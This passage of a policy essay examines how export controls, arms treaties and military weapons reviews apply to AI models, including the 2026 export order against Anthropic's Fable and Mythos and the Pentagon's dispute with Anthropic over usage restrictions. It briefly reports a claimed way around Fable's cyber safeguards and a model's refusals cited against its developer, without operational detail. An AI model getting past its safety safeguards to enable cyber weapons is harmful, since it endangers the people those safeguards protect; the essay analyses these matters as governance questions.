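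None of these rules applies to India, Saudi Arabia or Poland. An air force officer in any of these countries can use an unlisted American model to plan a bombing campaign, and the developer doesn't have to tell anyone. Where the rules do apply, the exporter must look into who the customer is and what they intend, but it doesn't have to find out how useful the model would be.

### When help becomes a defence service

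Weapons come under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers. Exporters need its approval to send items on the munitions list to nearly every country, including most allies. The regulations also cover technical data, meaning information required to design, make, operate or repair a listed item. General scientific principles and public information do not count as technical data.

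Defence services also need approval. These include helping foreigners to design, make or use listed weapons, and training foreign forces. The regulations define such training broadly enough to include "military advice".

A general-purpose model is not on the munitions list, because its developer did not design it for war. Software that a contractor builds around the model to direct artillery might well be on the list, and the contractor's engineers would then need approval before helping a foreign army install it. The developer's own staff could also need approval if they adapted a model to an ally's weapons.

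An army's use of an ordinary hosted model to learn how to plan an attack is harder to classify. A retired American colonel who gave the same answers for a fee would be giving military advice and would need approval. It is unclear whether a developer is also giving military advice when its model answers. The developer could argue that it supplies a general tool and never knew what the officers asked.

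Whether a supplier needs approval thus depends on how much military work it does, which is a poor guide to how much the army gains. A developer whose unmodified model doubles a headquarters' output may not need approval, even though a contractor that adds a map display to a weak targeting program may need it.

### The control on model weights

For a few months in 2025, models themselves seemed likely to join the dual-use list. In January, the outgoing Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced chips and created an entry for model weights. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes the entry as covering closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later used. The rule did not cover published weights. GAO, Congress's auditor, gives 15 May 2025 as the main compliance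 date.

Two days before that date, the Trump administration issued a press release that, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, announced only a planned rescission of the diffusion rule. The text therefore stayed in the regulations for 18 months, while the bureau declined to enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the entry for weights.

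The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed more about method than purpose. BIS, the bureau that wrote the Biden rule, said the rule made it easier to send chips to places that raised no security or foreign policy concerns. The Trump official who took over the bureau promised to share American AI with trusted countries "while keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

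The November 2026 rule works the same way. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule applies wherever the data centre is and whether the customer's work is military or civilian.

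The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. The stated worry was that these countries would leak chips, rather than that their own armed forces would become too strong.

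### The order against Fable

In June 2026, Commerce controlled two AI models directly, even though it had stopped enforcing the entry for weights. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. Three days later, Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

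The letter was an "is informed" notice, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence. Commerce had often used such notices to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second is the rule on military intelligence. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models.

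The underlying dispute was about hacking. According to Rozenshtein, former White House adviser David Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

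Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The government published no test results, so outsiders could not check either account.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two main objections to the order. First, the military-intelligence rule applies to a fixed list of countries, but the order covered every foreigner and did not name any intelligence use the models made possible. Second, the regulations treat giving technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export only if someone "releases" it, and in 2016 the bureau said potential access is not a release. Fable users see the model's answers but do not see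 its weights or code.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival copies some of a model's ability by training its own model on huge numbers of the first model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The claim about access therefore looks weak. The power to impose interim controls is harder to judge because nobody had tested it.

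On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to ask what tests lay behind the decision and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The second question was close to asking about uplift, because blocking Fable would have changed little if a foreign spy could find the same flaws with a free model. On 23 June, a legal technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026).

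Commerce relaxed the order for Mythos 5 on 26 June, letting a list of approved organisations use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and was satisfied with the safeguards. On 30 June, Commerce withdrew all controls on both models.

Anthropic restored Fable with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity work and promised to give the government access to future models before release, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Legion then dropped its suit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The withdrawal left open whether access to a hosted model counts as an export.

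The episode shows that the government can use its powers quickly against a model, but it had no duty to use them. Commerce did not have to examine Fable or compare it with the rival models that Anthropic said could do the same things. According to the Washington think tank CEPA, the order treated a British bank and a Russian spy alike, and it angered Europeans. The order's military-intelligence wording is also misleading about its scope, because the public argument was about software flaws, not targeting, planning or weapon design.

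### Do officials ever ask what a friend would gain?

For many items that Commerce controls for regional stability, officials do consider how much a recipient would gain. They assess whether an export could add to any country's military capabilities, including a friendly country's, in a way that would upset a region's military balance, contrary to American foreign policy interests. The text of BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* shows that the licence requirement for model weights was in the same part of the regulations, although weights had their own review policy.

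American arms law goes further by requiring the State Department to take into account whether an arms export would contribute to an arms race or make a conflict more likely to break out or escalate. Before a major arms sale to any Middle Eastern country other than Israel, the administration must determine that the sale will not harm Israel's "qualitative military edge". Officials can't do this properly without estimating how much the weapons would add to the forces of a friendly buyer such as Saudi Arabia. Such an estimate is very close to an assessment of conventional uplift, and it shows that governments can make one when the law requires it.

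Since 2020, Commerce has also considered the risk of human-rights abuse in almost all licence applications, including those for items it controls for other reasons. It could therefore refuse a licence for a sale to a partner government with a violent police force, even if the product would hardly change that government's military strength.

So export officials consider more than who the recipient is. But all these reviews begin with an application, and a general-purpose model rarely needs one. Suppose a friendly state with 100 howitzers and a border dispute wants to double the number of targets its artillery can hit. If it orders another 100 howitzers from the United States, officials will have to consider how the purchase would affect its neighbour. But it may get much of the same benefit without any official review by using a hosted model to find targets twice as fast, provided it has enough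 ammunition.

Reviewers can also approve a transfer because they find that the uplift is large. American officials, for example, may want Poland to be able to strike more targets, because a stronger Polish army might deter Russia. The assessment is still useful in such a case, even though it does not stop the transfer.

Exports to the closest allies get the fewest reviews. Since 2024, the American, Australian and British governments and approved companies in the three countries have been able to exchange most defence articles and services without individual licences. A contractor could therefore give British forces an American targeting tool with less scrutiny than if it were exporting the same tool to Brazil. This is reasonable if the main danger is that the tool will leak to an enemy, but it makes less sense if the aim is to assess how much the tool will add to military capability. British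 forces probably have better data and more trained staff than Brazilian forces do, so they could do more with the tool.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that it is unclear whether the White House's unpublished framework for testing models allows developers to share models with foreign governments. If the framework restricts such sharing, American officials may already be reviewing some transfers to allies and third states, but outsiders cannot tell what those officials ask.

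### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires member states to assess arms exports before authorising them. The exporting state must assess whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether someone could use the arms to commit or assist serious violations of humanitarian or human-rights law, or acts of terrorism or organised crime. It then considers whether it can reduce these risks, for example through agreed conditions. If an overriding risk remains, it must refuse the export.

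Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a member state may not authorise a transfer, whatever its benefits, if it knows that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. The treaty has no exception for allies, so France has the same obligation to assess a sale to Greece as one to Egypt. The treaty does not cover weapons that a state moves abroad for its own forces and continues to own.

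The treaty covers tanks, other armoured combat vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Members must also control ammunition for these weapons, and parts supplied in a form that lets someone assemble the weapon. The list does not include software or technical knowledge.

A general-purpose model therefore almost certainly does not count. A lawyer might argue that a model which steers a missile is one of the missile's parts, and that argument could succeed if the seller supplied the model in a kit with the rest of the missile. It fails for a model on a developer's server, because such a model doesn't enable anyone to assemble a weapon. If a state exports a finished missile with a model inside, the missile itself triggers the assessment, and officials ought to consider how much more accurate the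 model makes the missile.

The treaty does not bind the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The United States signed it in 2013 but never ratified it, and told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to. China joined in 2020. Members can choose to apply the treaty to more kinds of conventional arms than it lists, so some of them could begin assessing exports of military AI software without renegotiating the text.

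### European, British and Chinese rules

Many national control lists start from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on which arms and dual-use items to control. Its munitions list includes software specially designed for military command and intelligence, and for simulating military operations. The list could cover a targeting tool built for an army, but a general-purpose model is not specially designed for military use. Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* found that none of the widely accepted multilateral frameworks explicitly lists advanced AI models. Wassenaar's dual-use controls also exclude software "generally available to the public".

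Wassenaar members have agreed on questions to ask about a buyer of conventional weapons, including how the sale would affect the regional balance and how well the buyer could operate the weapons. These questions would suit an uplift assessment, but they are advisory, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. Adding military AI to the shared lists would be hard because changes require consensus and Russia is a member.

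The EU's dual-use regulation treats making software available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, which might cover a hosted model more easily than the American rules do. But it requires a licence only if the software is listed or a catch-all applies. The military catch-all applies to countries under an arms embargo and mostly covers items that will be put into weapons or used to make or maintain them, so it might not cover an embargoed army's use of a model to choose targets. Member states apply common criteria, including human rights and regional stability, to exports of items on the EU's military list, even when the buyer is friendly.

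Britain uses similar criteria. Its military catch-all has been wider than the EU's since 2022, when the government gained the power to require a licence for otherwise uncontrolled items going to the armed forces or police of embargoed countries and China. The government has to inform the exporter first, much as Commerce informed Anthropic. Neither catch-all covers an unlisted model that a developer supplies to an ordinary ally.

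China's Export Control Law, in force since 2020, covers military and dual-use items and lets the authorities control unlisted items that could endanger national security. Its arms export rules also require a sale to serve the buyer's legitimate self-defence and not harm regional peace. The Chinese government decides what these principles mean in each case, and American or European objections have no legal weight in China.

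### MizarVision and the limits of one country's controls

In 2026, MizarVision, a company in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, published satellite pictures of American forces in the Middle East. It owns no satellites but buys commercial images and uses AI to label the aircraft, ships and air defences in them. Asia Times says this can cut the time between a satellite pass and usable intelligence from days to hours. The software is a specialised image-recognition system, so the case is about military AI in general rather than frontier models.

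Open Source For You's *Chinese Open Source Satellite AI Allegedly Helped Iran Target US Bases* reports that MizarVision identified Patriot air-defence positions at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, and tagged dozens of aircraft there in a second post on 27 February. Iran struck the base less than 48 hours later. The Pentagon assessed that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used the data to prioritise targets. Asia Times considers it unresolved whether the posts informed the strikes.

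The timing alone is weak evidence. Iran already knew where a major American base was and would probably have attacked it anyway, so the labels could at most have helped it choose what to hit there. Aircraft can also move within two days. Estimating the uplift would require knowing what pictures Iran had from other sources and how long its own analysts would have needed to label them.

American controls had little effect on MizarVision. The US government can order American satellite firms to withhold pictures during sensitive operations, and American providers did delay their images of Prince Sultan Air Base. But the government cannot give such orders to a Chinese company that buys pictures from other countries. Washington could add MizarVision to the Entity List and make it harder for the company to get American chips, but it couldn't stop the company from labelling pictures with the equipment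 it already had. This fits Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading with export controls.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which China has joined, doesn't cover labelled photographs either, because they are not arms. The Chinese government has authority over MizarVision and reportedly owns 5.5 percent of it. But Beijing sees Iran as a friendly third state, so it has as little reason to object to the company's work as Washington would have if an American developer helped a US partner.

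## What must a state check before its own forces use a model, and can the developer object?

An army can adopt a model from its own country without an export licence, so the state must check its own purchase. Military lawyers assess whether a new weapon is lawful, and testers check whether equipment works. Neither group has to examine every decision-support system or estimate how much a model changes military power. A developer can refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic did in 2026. The Pentagon then banned its models and replaced most of them within seven months.

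| Check | Does it cover decision-support software? | What it asks | Does it ask how much military strength a model adds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review under Article 36 | Disputed | Would international law prohibit the weapon or method? | No |
| US legal review of weapons | Only if the software counts as part of a weapon | Is the weapon lawful? | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not if a person selects each target | Can people exercise enough judgment, and is the weapon reliable? | No |
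| Operational testing | If the software belongs to a programme under oversight | Does the equipment work in combat conditions? | Partly |
| Pentagon tests of new models | Yes | Is the model secure, and how well does it perform? | Partly |
| Net assessment | In principle | How do American forces compare with others? | For whole forces, not single models |

### Weapons reviews

The main international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, France, China and Russia. The United States, Israel, India and Iran have not ratified it. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results.

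Reviewers ask whether a weapon would cause needless suffering, whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and whether a treaty bans it. A shell that lands close to its target is easier to approve than one that might land anywhere in a village. But if a model let an army carry out 400 lawful strikes a day instead of 100, the increase wouldn't change the reviewers' conclusion, because a larger number of lawful strikes doesn't make a weapon unlawful.

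International lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. The article covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, and a headquarters that uses software to decide which buildings to consider first has arguably changed its method of fighting. On the other hand, software that ranks targets injures nobody by itself, and armies don't submit maps or binoculars for review. The broader reading makes sense for a system like Maven, whose errors can affect who dies, but would be excessive for a model that only summarises supply reports. A careful state would also repeat the review whenever it replaced the system's model, since a new model may make different mistakes.

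Under a policy dating from 1974, three years before the protocol, Pentagon lawyers must check the legality of any weapon the department intends to acquire. The armed services generally define weapons by their intended effect, such as injuring people or damaging property. A general-purpose model doesn't fit that definition, and targeting software fits only if it counts as part of a weapon. American lawyers may therefore review a missile without reviewing the model that proposed its target. Lawyers also advise commanders on particular strikes, but they review the choice of target rather than the software.

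### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also pass realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive the approvals in an emergency.

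A decision-support system falls outside these approval rules as long as a person selects the targets. The senior officials do not have to approve a model that lists 50 vehicles for an officer to select as targets one by one, but they do have to approve drones that an officer sends out to attack whatever vehicles the model finds. The military gain could be nearly the same in both cases, especially if the officer spends only a few seconds on each vehicle. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, so an AI agent that breaks into enemy networks by itself does not need this approval.

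The directive regulates autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. No American statute bans them either. A Pentagon promise to use a model only for lawful purposes therefore doesn't rule out using it in autonomous weapons, an issue that became important in the dispute with Anthropic.

### Testing whether the equipment works

Operational testing comes much closer to measuring uplift, because testers can compare a unit that has new equipment with one that doesn't. Congress has sometimes required such comparisons. In 2016, it told the Pentagon to compare the F-35 fighter with the older A-10 at supporting ground troops before retiring the A-10. A similar test of Maven with and without a frontier model would be an uplift study.

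The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent Pentagon office, oversees such tests. Congress created it in 1983, after failures that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. The office assesses whether weapons are effective, suitable, survivable and lethal in combat. Its clearest legal duties concern major acquisition programmes, and a $200 million contract for an AI prototype is too small to count as one. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) discusses whether Congress needs to write explicit requirements for overseeing fast-track and classified programmes.

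The office has also lost most of its staff. In August 2026, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter from members of the House and Senate armed services committees protesting against the cuts. Under a reorganisation that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in May 2025, the number of authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), some remaining staff had to oversee types of weapon in which they lacked expertise. By the end of July, the Pentagon had also removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether anyone has tested Maven in this way.

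The Pentagon tests new models before using them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes the procedure for Claude. Cloud companies and the Pentagon check a new model's security and give it prompts that imitate real work. They then compare its behaviour with baselines from other models and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations.

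This is close to an uplift study, but it tests the model alone rather than people working with it. The results are unpublished, and the ruling describes what the Pentagon does without identifying a rule that requires it to measure military gain.

### Speed against proof

The framework that accompanied President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI was broader than Directive 3000.09. It banned some uses of AI and set conditions for others that posed a high risk to national security or human rights, which could include decision-support systems. Agencies had to weigh a system's expected benefits against its risks and test it in realistic conditions. They did not have to compare how the same staff performed with and without the system.

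In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum. He told officials to review the policies that came out of that order but didn't cancel the memorandum by name. It may still have legal force, but the Pentagon's leaders now have other priorities. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* reports that Hegseth issued three memos in January 2026 to speed up the department's technology work. He said the department had been "running a peacetime science fair" while its rivals were arming for war.

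Slow testing is a serious problem. If developers release a better model every four months and a full evaluation takes six, the army will always be using an outdated one. Soldiers can also die because a useful tool arrived late. These are reasons to test faster, but an office with a quarter of its former staff will probably test more slowly or test less.

Shoker and Dorsey argue that before deploying a targeting system, states should have to show, in a way others can verify, that their forces can use it within the law. Companies would have to be open enough about their models to make this possible. In their view, the public should not have to wait for evidence of harm or rely on the companies' assurances.

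They also describe cuts to the staff who might do this work. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commanders avoid harming civilians, shrank from roughly 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. During the war with Iran, Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers.

The Pentagon says the centre still produced useful tools in that period, including a layer of information about civilians for Maven and an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 percent in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified this figure and that a faster check may be no more accurate. They add that better technology can raise the legal standard, because commanders must take feasible precautions and a good tool makes more precautions feasible.

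Nobody can prove in advance that a targeting system will never lead to an unlawful strike. A more practical standard might be that staff using the system at a wartime pace make no more errors per 100 targets than they did without it. The test would also show how many more targets they could handle, which is a large part of uplift. But a system could pass easily and still greatly strengthen an army, and Shoker and Dorsey's proposal would not then require anyone to consider whether that was desirable.

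### Who compares military strength?

Some officials do have the job of net assessment, which means comparing a country's forces with those of its rivals and studying how the balance may change. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, did this for the defence secretary and often looked 20 or 30 years ahead. On 13 March 2025 Hegseth ordered its closure, reassigned its staff and cancelled its contracts, as Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reported.

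Hegseth restored the office that October with a smaller budget. In June, the U.S. Department of Defense (2026) issued a list of key officials that still puts Net Assessment among former and disestablished positions, perhaps because the restored office no longer has a director of the old rank. American law also requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, to compare the capabilities of American and allied forces with those of potential adversaries.

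So some people in the American government do have to assess the military balance. Their assessments could include AI, and some secret ones probably do. But they cover whole armed forces, and no rule requires a new one when the Pentagon adopts a new model. The analysts also can't stop the Pentagon from adopting it. Their job is to help the United States stay ahead, so if they found that a model made American forces much stronger, they would probably recommend using it more.

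A government that wants uplift has its own reasons to measure it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, after briefing senior officials in several agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying Mythos around that time. The NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it would want to know how much the model helps with attack even if no law required it to find out. It would have much less reason to ask whether other countries might respond by attacking more themselves.

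### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes included outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

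Claude's role in the strike, if it had one, is also unknown. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether the strike had involved his company's tools. He has also said that a human makes the final decision. Both statements may be true, and together they show that a developer may learn little about how its own model is used. Vals AI's later experiments with satellite images of Minab don't establish Claude's role, because they used newer models and nobody knows what the targeting staff saw that day.

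An outdated record can mislead staff even without AI, but working faster gives them less time to notice it. Testers could measure this effect by planting 20 outdated records among 1,000 proposed targets and counting how many the staff catch at their old pace and at Maven's. If they caught 18 at the old pace and only eight at Maven's, the Pentagon would know before a war that the faster process needed an extra check. None of the reviews described above clearly requires such a test for decision-support software.

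### Anthropic's two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security users. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

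In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for general AI tools. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause allowing this in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

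Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. A developer is well placed to judge this because it knows how its model fails. Amodei also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a view about what the law should be, and Anthropic has no more authority on it than any other company or citizen.

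Neither restriction limited most conventional uplift. A headquarters that used Claude to propose four times as many targets, with an officer approving each one, would have stayed within Anthropic's terms. Amodei wrote publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. Shoker and Dorsey think such "red lines" set a very low bar because they focus on extreme cases and draw attention away from the targeting tools companies are already helping to build.

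The Pentagon's objection was about authority. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict, says humans make final calls*. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the government, argued in America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

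This is a strong argument against letting a company approve individual missions, but a weaker one against limits that both sides know before they sign, since the Pentagon can reject them and buy elsewhere. The facts fit neither description exactly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials phoned in real time, which would have given the company a say in some operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

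### The supply-chain designation

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if the company refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Hegseth also told defence contractors, suppliers and partners to stop doing business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. A day after it was signed, Michael wrote to Amodei about draft contract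 language, saying, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon had acted under two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition, partly because it cannot access a model after delivery.

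On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation of Anthropic under the other law, from 2018, by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. He held that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

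The courts applied different laws and emphasised different facts. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Katsas stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude beforehand, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both points are true, so a developer can influence how a model behaves through training but can't intervene during a war.

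On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

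Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to accept a developer's restrictions. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. A developer can therefore object by refusing to sign. The remaining legal dispute is over what the government may do to the developer afterwards, beyond cancelling the contract.

### What developers can see and refuse

A developer that does sign may know little about how its customer uses its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitoring system could not block anything. The contract banned autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the ban and would have learned of a breach only from someone else.

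Asking how the military used a model also carried a risk for the developer. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but Michael still cited the episode as a reason to treat Anthropic as a threat. Under the UN principles on business and human rights, a developer should ask such questions whenever its product might contribute to serious harm, but other companies may now be more reluctant to ask them.

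Contracts are another source of information for developers. In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of documents, many of them heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a lawsuit. They cover the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. These agreements tasked the companies with providing military uplift, by building prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

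Under the same agreements, the Pentagon could give developers test data for military tasks and briefings on missions and threats. The companies would report on how their models performed, forecast risks and take part in simulated scenarios. This exchange could give developers the military data they usually lack, removing one of the main obstacles to an uplift study. But the published parts of the agreements do not describe a duty to measure how much a model improves a unit's work, or to limit the model's use if the improvement is large. The redacted parts might contain one.

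Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that the public needs independent assessments. The same conflict applies when they report benefits, because a company that hopes to renew a $200 million contract has a reason to report a large uplift to its customer and a small one to its critics.

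OpenAI became more involved in military operations than the original agreements required. An amendment dated 27 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's deadline, lets it place engineers with combatant commands and other combat units. Those engineers might see much more than Anthropic could. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents The Intercept received on Google and xAI contain no such section.

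According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's agreement with the Pentagon reflected a ban on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement of "human responsibility for the use of force". OpenAI has since said that the signed agreement also rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. This ban is stricter than the requirement of human responsibility, because a commander can be responsible for a drone that chooses its own targets, as for a minefield, without approving each attack.

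A model's training can also lead it to refuse tasks that the contract allows. In two of the documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize such refusals. OpenAI and the department said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. Even without that provision, a supplier whose model often refused tasks would risk losing the customer, since refusals were part of the case against Anthropic.

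### Replacing Claude

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced that SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle had agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). With eight suppliers, the department is much less exposed to any one company's refusal.

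Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because the leading developer can change from month to month.

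Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its own models out of uses it considered unsafe, but it probably did little to limit what American forces could do. The excuse Thompson criticised, that someone else would do it anyway, was an accurate prediction in this case. A refusal by all the leading developers might have had a much larger effect.

Officials could also have measured uplift by comparing staff's results before and after the switch, since the same people used the same Maven system with Claude and then with its replacements. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacks, such as agents and access to email. These remarks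 concern convenience and office work, and the Pentagon has not published a comparison of how well its forces found targets with each model.

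## Which cases does no one have to assess, and is that a fault?

No published rule required the Pentagon to compare Claude with its replacements. Whether a rule requires an assessment depends mostly on who receives the help. Software that guides a drone to a vehicle illustrates this. Anthropic notes that on Ukraine's current attack drones, an operator picks the target and onboard software steers for the last few hundred metres. The best models can already write such software well enough to hit easy targets in simulation.

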